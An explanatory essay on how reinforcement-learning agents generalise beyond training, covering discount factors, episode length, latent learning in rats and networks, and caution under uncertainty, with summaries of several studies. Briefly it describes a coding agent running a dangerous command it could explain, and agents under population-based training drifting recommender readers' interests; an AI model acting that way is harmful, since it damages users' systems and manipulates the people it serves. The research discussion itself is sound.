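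*The LoCA Regret* (2020) applied an earlier version of the test to MuZero, a planning system with excellent scores on Atari games. On a simple car-driving task, MuZero adapted much better than a model-free agent but fell well short of ideal planning. Engineers who give a delivery robot a learned model of its building would therefore still need to change a reward and watch what the robot does, because they can't predict the result from a good score on the original job.

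### The test psychologists use on animals

The distinction between stored values and planning comes partly from experiments on rats. In a *reward devaluation* test, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive away from the lever, for example by letting the rat eat its fill. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing delivers no food, so the rat can't learn from new practice during the test. If it presses less than before, it must have connected the lever to the food and the food to its current value. If it presses as much as before, it is acting on a stored value or habit.

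According to Russek and colleagues, rats with damage to one part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, stop adjusting their behavior when a reward loses its value. Rats with damage to a neighboring part keep adjusting even after very long training, which normally makes the behavior rigid.

Two related tests change what the lever does. In *omission*, pressing prevents a reward that would otherwise arrive. In *contingency degradation*, the food arrives whether or not the rat presses. The rat usually experiences the new arrangement in both tests, so they measure how quickly it learns to stop pressing.

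Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023) simulated both in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*. Their agent chose between pressing a lever, which gave a reward of 1 with 50% probability, and leisure, which always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the rewards changed for another 750 trials. In the omission version, pressing then gave no reward and leisure gave 0.6 on average. Leisure here resembles patience in the delivery robot's case, because doing less gave a poor reward in training and then became the best choice.

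The longer the agent was first trained, the more it still pressed the lever at the end. The agent had two networks, one that chose actions and a simpler one that learned to imitate it. Training penalized the first for departing from the second, like a KL penalty toward a reference model, except that this reference changed as the agent did. The imitator had learned little of the habit after short training, but after long training it strongly favored pressing, so the penalty kept the first network close to the old behavior. Removing the imitator weakened the effect. An ordinary policy gradient would also produce some delay, because longer training makes the agent choose leisure less often, and a rarely chosen action recovers slowly.

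In the version labeled contingency degradation, pressing earned no reward, while leisure still earned 0.1. This is closer to ending the reward than to the classic test, in which free food keeps arriving. The agent's weights also changed throughout the 750 trials, so the simulation measures the speed of retraining, not whether an agent could respond to devaluation on its first attempt.

### Rats that learned without food

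In the first half of the twentieth century, many psychologists thought reward strengthened a connection between a stimulus and a response. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes their favorite analogy, a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. On this view, a rat that finds no food in a maze should learn little about the way to the food box.

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett reported that rats that had explored a maze without food showed little sign of learning, but once food appeared, they improved much faster than rats new to the maze. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, an idea Edward Tolman developed over the next two decades. In the best-known experiment, which *Tell me why* summarizes, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. The first group found food at the end from the first day and steadily got faster. The second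 never found food and improved only a little. The third found none until the eleventh day, then caught up with the first group and went on to run even faster.

Tolman argued that the rats had built a *cognitive map* of the maze. They had at least learned something about its layout before that knowledge helped them get a reward. The maze itself may have been slightly rewarding, since *Tell me why* attributes the second group's slight improvement to the small reward of getting out. The evidence for Tolman's broader claims is also mixed. In the meta-analysis *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, Duvelle and Grieves found that a famous experiment on rats taking novel shortcuts replicates poorly. This somewhat weakens the case for a flexible, complete map, but latent learning doesn't depend on that result.

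What an animal learns without reward also depends on where it goes. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which some rats left the maze only after reaching the empty food location, while others left from arbitrary spots. Both groups later learned faster than unexposed rats, and the first group learned fastest.

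Menezes and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a neural network that learned successor features. It explored for 50 trials with no reward, then trained for 50 more with a reward at the goal. Exploration helped, especially when the unrewarded trials had ended at the future goal. A comparison agent that learned from replayed experience without successor features did not show this difference between kinds of exploration. Latent learning made the successor-feature agent's retraining faster, but the agent still needed some rewarded trials.

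### Why neural networks miss what they have seen

Most neural networks seem much worse at this than rats. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues argue in *Latent learning* (2025) that training stores information in a form tied to the task at hand. Suppose a model reads "Plato taught Aristotle" and practices answering "Who did Plato teach?" Training adjusts its weights so that "Plato" leads to "Aristotle", but nothing makes "Aristotle" lead to "Plato". When later asked who taught Aristotle, the model fails, though it answers easily if the original sentence is in its context.

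One test used 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into others. The training data included every codebook's full definition, but for some codebooks it had no examples of encoding certain symbols. The model could reproduce the definitions of those symbols, and it could encode them when the definition was in its context. Without the definition there, it scored close to zero on encoding them. A second test, which held out the reverse form of 200 facts, gave the same result.

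In the third test, which used more natural text, the model did fairly well on held-out facts when related facts provided clues to the answer. For example, a model that has read about many winged birds can guess that eagles have wings. When Lampinen and colleagues weakened those clues, the model did worse. They suspect that similar associations explain some apparent successes in other work, such as when a model combined facts from separate documents to work out that a fictional company's chatbot should answer in German.

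Their last test gave an agent the same problem as the rats. The agent learned to find objects in thousands of mazes. Each maze contained 20 objects, 5 of which were never its goal during training. The agent passed these 5 many times and was also trained to reconstruct everything it saw, so it had not simply ignored them. It still did much worse at finding them than at finding its usual goals, and some of its successes came from searching the maze from scratch.

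To fix this, the researchers placed a relevant earlier document or episode in the model's context before each task, usually along with some irrelevant ones. This nearly solved the codebook and reversal tests. The maze agent also improved significantly, but it still performed far below its level on familiar goals. Neither irrelevant records alone nor larger training batches helped.

Retrieval worked well only when the model had also practiced using information in its context. Without training examples that encouraged this, scores on the held-out items were about 12% for reversals and 6% for codebooks, even with the right record available. The maze agent also needed a variety of training mazes. When it trained by reinforcement learning on 100 mazes instead of 3,072, retrieval no longer helped much.

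These results are probably an upper limit on what retrieval can do, because the researchers chose the relevant record. A real agent has to find it among everything it has stored, often before it knows the record matters. In another version of the maze test, the retrieved routes even had to start near the agent's current position.

### What the record has to contain

An agent can work out a newly valuable behavior without retraining only if it has recorded the consequences that now matter and can consult that record when it chooses what to do. An agent that can't do this may still behave well sometimes. For example, a robot that drives gently everywhere out of habit may happen to protect glass. But its designer would just be lucky, and a different change in conditions could make the same habit harmful.

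The delivery robot's battery refilled automatically in training, so whether the robot can learn to save energy without retraining depends on what its designers chose to record. If its features include the energy each trip uses, the company can change the weight on energy from zero to a negative number, and the robot can immediately rank its stored policies by energy use. If they include only the battery's charge level, which was always full in training, no choice of weights will help. A model-based robot trained in the same simulator has a worse problem because it has learned that batteries don't run down, so it may plan carefully for an eight-hour shift and still run out of power halfway through.

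The same is true of the glassware. No parcel ever broke in the simulator, so the robot has no record of breakages. But it may have recorded how much each route jolts its cargo, in which case an engineer only needs to add a penalty for jolts. Neither more planning nor a better memory of the same ten-minute episodes would supply that penalty.

A language model usually starts with a much richer record from pretraining, and its more likely failure is not consulting that record. A coding agent may correctly explain why a command is dangerous when asked, yet run it when told only to free some disk space. Memory systems for deployed agents can address this failure by adding a relevant warning or past incident to the agent's context. This helps much less if the agent sees the warning but has not learned to change its next action in response to such information.

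## Patience, discount factors and episode length

A robot with an accurate map of its building may still fail to wait for a better route because its training gave late rewards little or no weight. The discount factor γ and the episode length determine that weight, and engineers often choose both for reasons unrelated to patience.

### The waiting rule

An agent that discounts tries to maximize its *return*, the sum of its future rewards with each one reduced for delay:

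G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait k steps for a reward of R. Waiting is better only if γ^k·R is greater than 1, which puts a limit on the wait:

k < ln R / (−ln γ)

With R = 3, the longest worthwhile wait is about 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and about 109 steps at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 there is no limit. The table shows what the delayed reward of 3 is worth at the moment of choice.

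| Steps to wait | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 | Which agent waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.77 | 2.85 | Both |
| 10 | 1.05 | 2.71 | Both |
| 20 | 0.36 | 2.45 | Only γ = 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1.10 | Only γ = 0.99 |
| 200 | Almost 0 | 0.40 | Neither |

If training only offers waits of ten steps or fewer, the best policy is the same at both values of γ. Engineers who watch the two agents in training can't tell which one would wait 50 steps for the same reward. The difference appears only once the job offers longer waits.

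Because γ applies once per step, its effect also depends on how long a step lasts. If an engineer makes the delivery robot decide twice as often without changing γ, a delayed reward loses the same share of its value in half the time. On a long shift, the robot gives up eight minutes of deliveries to wait for the porter, then delivers a third faster. If it makes one decision a minute, waiting is worthwhile when γ^8 × 4/3 is greater than 1, so γ must be above about 0.965. If it makes one decision a second, γ must be above about 0.9994. Even a γ of 0.99 per second cuts the value of a reward eight minutes away to less than 1% of its undiscounted value.

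### When the episode ends first

If a reward arrives after the episode has ended, no rollout contains it, so it adds nothing to the return, however high γ is. Even with γ = 1, the delivery robot gets a higher return in its ten-minute simulation by not waiting for the porter, because too little of the benefit arrives before the cutoff.

Some time limits are part of the task, such as a building's closing time. Others exist only because simulation costs money, and the real job would have continued. Algorithms that learn values can treat these two cases differently. *GEM* (Liu, Sims and colleagues, 2025) describes a training library for language agents that, like most such libraries, reports separately whether an episode finished or ran out of time. The algorithm counts future reward as zero if the task is over, but if the episode only ran out of time, it can use its own estimate of the last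 state's value in place of the missing rewards, which is a form of *bootstrapping*.

Bootstrapping can teach some patience even in short episodes. For the robot with γ = 0.99 per minute, delivering one parcel a minute forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 parcels. With the side door open, the robot delivers 4/3 parcels a minute, which is worth 133. After an eight-minute wait, that is worth 0.99^8 × 133, or about 123, so waiting is better. The robot could learn this in ten-minute episodes if it sometimes completed the wait and its observations did not include the time remaining.

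This works because faster trips already earn rewards before the cutoff, so the robot only has to extrapolate that those rewards will continue. It can't do the same for a bonus that the company pays at the end of an eight-hour shift, because the simulator never includes that bonus. Most language-model training doesn't extrapolate past the cutoff at all. Yang and colleagues found that nearly all methods assign credit from the rewards that a finished attempt earned, with no estimate of what would have come next.

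### Why a low discount factor can be useful

An engineer who cares about the whole shift may still train with a low γ, because estimates of the distant future are unreliable when data is scarce. If the robot's estimate of its reward per step is off by 0.1, its estimate of long-run value can be off by 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. With a lower γ, the robot ignores some real consequences but estimates the rest more accurately.

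A *regularizer* is anything that discourages a model from fitting noise in its data, often a penalty added to the training objective. For several *temporal-difference* methods, which update each value from the estimated value of the next state, lowering γ is equivalent to adding such a penalty. The benefit depends on the size and distribution of the data and on how quickly the environment moves away from its starting state. The γ in a training script may therefore be a poor guide to how patient the designers wanted the agent to be.

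The agent becomes impatient anyway, and raising γ at deployment can't fix this because its stored action values already include the discount. At γ = 0.9, a stored value of 0.81 could mean a reward of 0.81 now or a reward of 1 two steps later. At γ = 0.99, those rewards would be worth 0.81 and 0.98. The agent can't tell from the stored value which case applies, so it has to learn its values again.

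Successor features have the same problem, since they also depend on γ. A model-based agent can do better by replanning with a higher γ, as long as its model is accurate over the longer horizon. A policy network trained by policy gradients, including a language model trained this way, encodes only how likely it is to choose each action, so it has no discount factor to adjust.

### Discounting in language models

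Yang and colleagues give the usual reason for training language models without a discount (γ = 1): a response has a finite length, so the sum of its rewards can't grow forever. Liu and colleagues add a practical reason. GRPO was designed for single responses, and developers often extend it to long tasks by treating the whole interaction as one action, which leaves no later steps to discount.

With a discount factor of γ = 1, a correct answer gets the same reward after 10,000 tokens as after 100, so the model has no incentive to hurry. It has an incentive to take longer only if that improves the result before the cutoff.

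The effect of a lower discount factor γ depends on what counts as a step. With γ = 0.99 per token, the reward for a correct answer at the end of 1,000 tokens is multiplied by about 0.00004. With γ = 0.99 per turn, the reward for a success after 20 turns is multiplied by 0.82.

Liu and colleagues tested discounting by turn on a guessing game. A Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters had to find a hidden number between 1 and 50, and after each guess it was told whether the number was larger or smaller. The best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range each time and never needs more than six guesses. Lower values of γ led the model to use fewer turns and move closer to binary search. The game has only one reward, so the model didn't forfeit any by finishing sooner.

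Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to mathematics. They multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens. For γ close to 1, the value of a policy is approximately:

p·(1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

where p is the probability of success and L is the average length of a successful attempt. The first factor dominates as γ approaches 1. Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest available success rate and, among policies that share this rate, the shortest successful attempts.

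How close the discount factor γ must be to 1 depends on the task. Suppose checking an answer takes 200 tokens and raises accuracy from 80% to 90%. The check is worthwhile only if γ^200 is greater than 0.8/0.9, so γ must be above about 0.9994. The model should keep checking at γ = 0.9999 but stop at γ = 0.999.

When the discount factor γ is below 1, a step that never changes the result still reduces the discounted reward by delaying it. Discounting therefore penalizes unrewarded behaviors that would otherwise be neutral. For example, a coding agent that uses a turn to warn a repository's owner before a risky command loses nothing if γ = 1 and it has plenty of turns, but it loses some reward under any discount by turn.

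In the experiments, discounting shortened responses with little loss of accuracy. On grade-school problems, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model used 22% fewer tokens, and its accuracy stayed at 91.1%. On the harder MATH problems, its responses shrank from 491 tokens to 385, and accuracy slipped from 64.8% to 64.6%. The results for larger models were mixed but mostly good. Microsoft's Phi-4 improved from 51% to 61% on one competition set, and on another it fell from 36.9% to 35.7% while using a third fewer tokens.

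Ayoub and colleagues chose γ for each model by finding the setting with the shortest responses that kept training accuracy at the undiscounted level. Their results therefore show that developers can find a γ that doesn't reduce accuracy. Lowering γ further on a smaller model could reduce accuracy. Accuracy on the grade-school problems also fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point when the discounted token count included the final answer, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

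### Efficiency or impatience

Efficiency means reaching the same result in fewer steps, while impatience means accepting a worse result because it comes sooner. Discounting rewards both, so a shorter average episode length doesn't show which an agent has learned.

In *ProCredit*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of impatience. They trained three Qwen models on AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps where a typical request is to move one alarm earlier and turn off the others. Their method reruns the task's acceptance checks after every turn and gives each turn credit for the progress that follows. With a discount factor of γ = 1, the models completed 71.5%, 78.2% and 78.7% of the ordinary test tasks, from smallest to largest. With γ = 0.95 per turn, they completed 68.5%, 68.2% and 65.1%.

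The discounted models did use fewer turns. The figures for the middle model, with nine billion parameters, show what it gave up.

| Task difficulty | Turns, γ = 1 | Turns, γ = 0.95 | Success, γ = 1 | Success, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16.4 | 14.0 | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Medium | 21.5 | 18.0 | 78.7% | 64.8% |
| Hard | 31.2 | 24.1 | 19.4% | 9.8% |

Ma and colleagues attribute the losses to a "length tax". Adding a turn that changes nothing delays every later reward by one step, so at γ = 0.95 the turns before it lose 5% of the value still to come. The discount is the same for an idle turn as for necessary preparation. They write that the losses fall on medium and hard tasks, which is broadly right, although the nine-billion-parameter model also lost nearly seven points on easy ones.

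In one variant, Ma and colleagues applied the discount only to groups in which all eight attempts at a task had succeeded, so it favored shorter successes over longer ones. The success rate still fell from 78.2% to 73.6% in the mid-sized model and from 78.7% to 74.3% in the largest, while the smallest model hardly changed. A plausible explanation is that the models learned to be brief on tasks where brevity did not reduce success, then carried the habit over to tasks that needed more steps.

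A weaker discount did much less harm in *IterResearch* (Chen, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), which trained an agent to research questions on the web. Round t of a successful attempt that ended at round T earned a reward of γ^(T−t). With γ = 0.995, the agent averaged 18.0 rounds, compared with 19.1 for a version trained without the discount. Its average accuracy on six benchmarks was 49.1%, compared with 48.3%, though it scored one point lower on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts.

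The two studies differ in their tasks and methods, but the strength of the discount probably explains much of the contrast. In an 18-round success, the first action of Chen and colleagues' agent still receives 92% of the reward, whereas in a 24-turn success with γ = 0.95, the first action receives only 31%. Developers who want efficient agents that aren't impatient should therefore check γ raised to the number of turns in their hardest tasks, because even a value like 0.95 discounts the final reward heavily over 30 turns.

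These discounts also apply per turn rather than per unit of time. If a coding agent starts an hour-long test run with one command and reads the result in the next turn, its reward is discounted over two turns, compared with about sixty if it checks on the run every minute. Discounting by turn can therefore leave an agent willing to wait for hours but discourage it from checking on the run in the meantime.

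### From short training to long tasks

Training on short tasks can sometimes prepare an agent for long ones. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when an agent that is given goals to reach, such as locations, will reach distant goals after training only on nearby ones.

Their answer depends on a property they call *planning invariance*:

π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w)

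Here s is the current state, g is the goal, and w is a waypoint that a planner would choose on the way to g. When the equation holds, the policy makes the same move toward the distant goal as toward the waypoint. For example, a robot heading for the far wing should leave the office by the same door as one heading only for the elevator on the way there.

If the robot can handle every trip of up to 10 meters, and it begins a 20-meter trip as it would begin the trip to the halfway point, then it can also handle 20 meters. Repeating the argument gives 40 meters, then 80, and eventually the whole building. Myers and colleagues prove this for policies that minimize a learned distance d obeying the triangle inequality:

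d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g)

The distance may differ by direction, since going down a one-way corridor is easier than coming back. The proof also requires the policy to be optimal for all nearby goals from every starting point. This requirement is necessary because a policy that ignores the goal and moves at random satisfies planning invariance perfectly but rarely reaches the goal.

Real agents only approximate the result. In a small navigation task, a method built around the triangle inequality kept about 80% of its success rate each time the distance doubled, while some methods with a simpler distance measure kept about 50%. After three doublings, the first method would keep about half of its original success rate and the others about an eighth. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals within 10 meters and tested it on more distant ones. Some of the skill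 carried over, but no method generalized perfectly.

This kind of generalization helps an agent complete longer tasks more than it helps the agent wait for larger rewards. A delivery robot that has mastered every short trip may well manage a long one. But an eight-hour shift includes states that no ten-minute episode contained, such as a nearly empty battery. The proof doesn't cover those states, or choices between a small reward now and a larger one later. Myers and colleagues caution that planning invariance for an arbitrary reward doesn't necessarily produce horizon generalization, even if the agent behaves perfectly over short horizons.

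Chen and colleagues' language-model research agent shows similar endurance. It had at most 32 rounds per question in reinforcement learning, but they later let it use up to 2,048. As the limit rose from 2 rounds to 2,048, accuracy on 200 BrowseComp questions rose from 3.5% to 42.5% according to one part of the paper, and from 5.5% to 50.1% according to another. Either way, the agent kept improving well past its training limit of 32 rounds, where its accuracy was 15.2% in one comparison. With the 2,048-round limit, it used only 80 rounds on average.

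The agent's memory is probably part of the explanation. After each round, the system rebuilds the input from the question, a running report, and the latest action and its result. The input at round 1,000 therefore looks much like the input at round 10, whereas an agent that keeps its entire history would face an input far longer than any it saw in training. The experiment also shows that a mild discount in training doesn't prevent long searches later. However, each extra round offered another chance to find the answer, so the agent never had to turn down a smaller reward to continue.

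### A cost of training on distant goals

Training on distant goals from the start can make an agent worse at reaching nearby ones. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trained simulated robots from recordings. Their method takes a moment in a recording, treats some later state as the goal, and teaches the policy which action led there. They varied how far ahead the goals were.

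In the tests, an ideal planner broke each task into subgoals, so a policy only had to reach nearby goals. Policies trained only to imitate the recordings still performed much worse when their training goals were more distant. Policies trained with reinforcement learning declined less, and how much less depended on the training objective.

A distant goal gives an agent little information about what to do next. A robot can put three cubes in their places in six different orders, and all six end in the same arrangement, so a picture of that arrangement doesn't show which cube to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the information a future state carries about the current action can't increase as that state gets further away. When the goal provides little information, the network learns to rely on the current state instead. They found that the network then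 became less sensitive to goals at every distance, including close ones that would have been useful.

They tested this explanation by training long-horizon policies to respond to the current state as short-horizon policies do. On the three-cube task, this raised success from 4% to 30%. The policies also became more sensitive to their goals, though the training had not directly targeted that.

Some policies still performed well when training included distant goals but sampled nearby ones more often, so distance alone did not determine the damage. Engineers preparing the delivery robot for long shifts would therefore do well to keep short trips in its training, whether they lengthen episodes all at once or gradually.

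### Myopic agents that learned to invest

Designers sometimes want an impatient agent. A news recommender that maximizes only the next click gains nothing by changing its readers' tastes to make later clicks easier to predict. Setting γ to 0 should guarantee this impatience, because the agent's objective then excludes all rewards after the current step.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested agents in a prisoner's dilemma where each agent plays against its own past self. Defecting raises the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. Cooperating therefore gives a higher discounted return only if the discount factor γ is above 1/2. An agent with γ = 0 should defect, and agents trained with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, almost always did.

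Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side, regularly compares their latest rewards, and replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had been cooperating now received higher rewards as a result, so the outer loop copied them. Cooperation often became the dominant behavior, especially in large populations with frequent selection, even though every agent still learned with γ = 0.

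A second outer loop, which used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over several steps, also produced cooperation. When the outer loop covered only one step, REINFORCE stopped producing cooperation but population-based training still did, which suggests a second cause besides the longer time scale.

Q-learning, which stores action values, suggested what that cause might be. With no outer loop and γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent tends to repeat its previous move, so it mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, or defects after defecting, for a reward of −1/2. The agent can't see its previous move, so it may attribute the difference in reward to its current one.

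Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving the agents between copies of the environment at every step, so that each agent's investment benefited whichever agent came next. This brought cooperation close to its original level in most settings, although cooperation still reached 20% with small populations and very frequent selection. The same method didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made readers' interests change faster and further.

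The discount factor in a training script therefore only partly determines an agent's patience. A company that trains several delivery robots on ten-minute episodes and keeps whichever does best over a full shift is also selecting for patience, even though no episode rewarded it. The same could happen when developers choose among versions of a language model by their results on long tasks. The effect would probably be much weaker for language models, since Krueger and colleagues' agents had a single adjustable parameter and went through many rounds of selection.

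### Stated preferences and actual waiting

Economists measure patience with *intertemporal choices*, such as between $100 today and a larger sum in a year. Someone who finds $100 today and $125 in a year equally attractive has a yearly discount factor of 0.8. Researchers can put the same questions to a language model and calculate a discount factor from its answers.

That number may be unrelated to the γ used in training. A model's answers about money draw on pretraining text about savings, interest and self-control, and on later training in how to give sensible advice. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code never requires it to choose between payments a year apart. When the model works as an agent, delays are measured in turns or tokens instead of months, and it may have learned to treat those delays quite differently.

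Waiting can also require an agent to make the same decision many times, as when the robot waits for the porter. An agent that says it would wait, and continues with 95% probability at each of 20 progress checks, completes the wait only 36% of the time. If it could commit to the whole wait with one command, and did so with the same 95% probability, it would complete the wait 95% of the time. The agent could consistently say it would wait in both cases, but its answer would predict its behavior only in the second.

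A good test would offer the same choice between an immediate reward and a later one both as a question and as a task. It would vary whether the wait takes one action or twenty, and whether it uses up turns or only clock time. It would also include waits that lead to nothing better than the immediate reward, because otherwise an agent that always waits would get a perfect score.

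## Caution in reinforcement-learning agents trained without danger

Caution differs from patience because its value depends on what the agent doesn't know. An agent that knows exactly where the danger is can steer around it at full speed. Caution can therefore be the best behavior in a new setting even if it never was in any training environment.

### A safe action that is never the best one

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a fork between two corridors. One leads to the correct office, which earns 1 point. The other ends at a stairwell, where a fall subtracts 2 points. The robot can also stay where it is and earn nothing.

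| Action | Office on the left | Office on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Go right | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Staying is always a mistake when the robot knows the building, so training in a thousand known buildings will make it rare, even though it is the best choice when the robot can't tell which corridor is which. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) uses the same payoffs to prove that the best policy under uncertainty may consist entirely of actions that are wrong in every possible environment. An agent could therefore learn the best policy for each building and still have no way to combine them into the best policy under uncertainty.

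The proof covers policies without memory. A robot with memory could try a corridor, lose half a point on average, and then know the way for its second trip, so exploring would yield a net gain after two trips. But if a fall ends the shift, the robot should stay whenever the points lost in a fall exceed what it could gain on the remaining trips.

Even slight uncertainty about the environment can matter. If an action earns 1 in 99% of possible environments and loses 150 in the rest, its average value is 0.99 − 1.5 = −0.51. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy can be optimal in nearly all the environments an agent might face and still do worse on average than choosing actions at random.

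### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues build a general account of this problem from two standard models. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes an environment by its states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving between states. In a *partially observed* MDP (POMDP), the agent sees only part of the state.

After training on data D, an ideal agent would hold a belief P(M | D) about which environment M it will meet next. In the *epistemic POMDP*, each episode begins by drawing one M from this belief, and the agent acts in M until the episode ends. The agent observes the ordinary state s but not which M it is in, so the full state is the pair (M, s).

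Caution can help even when an agent can observe everything relevant in its environment. Ghosh and colleagues describe a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. A hand-drawn map shows exactly where they are, but the robot has learned to read such maps from only a few zoos. It could instead peek through the windows of every enclosure, which finds the otters 95% of the time in any zoo. Using the map works best in every training zoo, so the robot learns to rely on it. If it misreads more than 5% of new maps, peeking would be the better strategy in new zoos.

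Let J_M(π) be the expected return of policy π in environment M. The central proposition is:

J_po(π) = E[J_M(π) | D]

The left side is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return when deployed. The best policy for the epistemic POMDP is therefore also the best policy for the new setting, given the training data.

This follows almost directly from the definition, but it assumes that the real environment is a typical draw from the *prior*, the belief held before seeing any data. If the prior gives no weight to breakable parcels, the best policy in the epistemic POMDP is to drive as fast as before.

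### A confident agent repeats its mistake

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and has to choose its type from ten labels. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and guesses again, for up to 20 guesses. They trained an agent on 10,000 pictures with DQN, an algorithm that uses a neural network to store action values.

On new pictures, the agent either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out. Changing its answer after a mistake had never raised its reward, because a well-trained agent makes no mistakes on the training pictures.

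To see the cost, suppose the agent's evidence about a new picture supports "boot" with 70% probability, "sneaker" with 20% and "sandal" with 10%:

- Always guessing "boot" costs 20 points whenever it is wrong, or 6 on average.
- Trying the labels in order of probability costs 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 on average.
- An agent that can't remember its guesses should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. This costs about 1.6.

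All three agents would earn a perfect score in training. In the experiment, the agent that tried labels in order of probability and the one that guessed at random after its first mistake both did better on new pictures than the ordinary agent.

However, adding randomness everywhere isn't a general solution. An agent should walk straight to the exit in a maze like those from training, and try random turns only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues show that standard bonuses for random behavior can fail badly because they encourage randomness whether or not the agent is unsure.

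Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalizes them for disagreeing. With 200 training levels per game, it clearly outscored PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, on new levels of three video games and matched it on a fourth. With only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO got worse on new mazes as it trained and ended up scoring below its random starting policy, while LEEP did not. This is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty helps agents generalize, but not that it makes them cautious. LEEP keeps any action that at least one of its policies favors, which makes it more likely to try different actions.

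### Agents that met danger in only a few places

Even agents that were punished for entering danger during training may fail to avoid it in new settings. DeepMind (2017) described an agent that learned to avoid lava in a small grid world but ran straight into it when the lava moved.

In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) tested whether more training environments would solve this. Their agents moved around 5-by-5 grids, each with walls, a goal that added 1 point and a lava square that subtracted 1 point. An episode also ended after 50 steps, with no reward. In the harder version, the agent saw only the squares near it and uncovered the map as it moved.

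DQN agents trained on between 1 and 1,000 maps were tested on new maps without further learning. In the harder version, agents entered the lava on roughly a tenth of the new maps or fewer, but the rate did not fall to zero, even for agents that had trained on 1,000 maps and performed almost perfectly on them. Agents that failed to reach the goal often ended up in the lava, although an unsure agent could have waited safely for the 50 steps to run out.

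Kenton and colleagues tried two main remedies. One was an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately on the same task from different starting weights. They averaged the action values of nine networks so that one network's overestimate of a move would have little effect. In one test position, an agent using a single network would have stepped into the lava, but the nine-network average was highest for a safe move.

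The other remedy was a *blocker*, a separate network trained to predict which moves end in lava. If it predicted more than a 50% chance of catastrophe for the agent's preferred move, the agent had to consider its next-ranked move. If no move passed, the episode ended.

Both remedies reduced catastrophes, even with few training maps, but did not eliminate them. With more than 100 training maps, the blocker alone solved fewer new maps than the ordinary agent, possibly because it rejected too many safe moves. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the work, later reported fewer catastrophes with no loss in the share of maps solved.

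A blocker like this can stop only the last move before a disaster. This limit mattered when the researchers moved to CoinRun, a platform game where a jump takes about five steps to land and the agent can't change course in the air. OATML reports that averaging five agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes there. They suspect that the average favored different agents' plans from one step to the next, which made the behavior incoherent.

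The ensemble was more useful for warning of catastrophes. When the five agents had trained on only 10 levels, their disagreement helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead, which was early enough to block a move but often too late to undo a jump. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on 200 levels.

### Working out which action is cautious

A designer can make an agent cautious by telling it which actions are safe. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) wanted an agent to learn which ones are safe on its own.

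In their simplest task, the agent sees a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten name a digit and earn 1 point if correct. The eleventh amounts to asking for help and always earns 0.25 points. Once an agent can read the digits, asking for help is never the best choice. The researchers then showed the trained agents pictures of clothing. An agent that relied on a single network's predicted rewards asked for help less than 2% of the time.

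Their method has two stages. First, they train 2,000 networks to predict the reward of each action from the digit pictures. The networks start from different weights and get the examples in different orders, so their predictions can match on digits but differ on a picture of a boot.

Then an algorithm called *k-of-N counterfactual regret minimization* computes a policy for the new pictures. In each round, it draws N of the reward networks, finds the k under which the current policy scores worst, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. If k is small relative to N, the policy after 100 rounds still does well under pessimistic predictions. If k equals N, the policy maximizes the average prediction.

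Suppose four networks, given a picture of a boot, predict rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for answering "7". All four predict 0.25 for asking for help, because help always earned that in training. An ordinary agent answers "7", because the average prediction of 0.4 is higher than 0.25. A cautious agent uses the worst prediction for each action, so it compares 0 with 0.25 and asks for help. Because the networks' predictions for help match, the agent can identify it as the safe choice without anyone labeling it.

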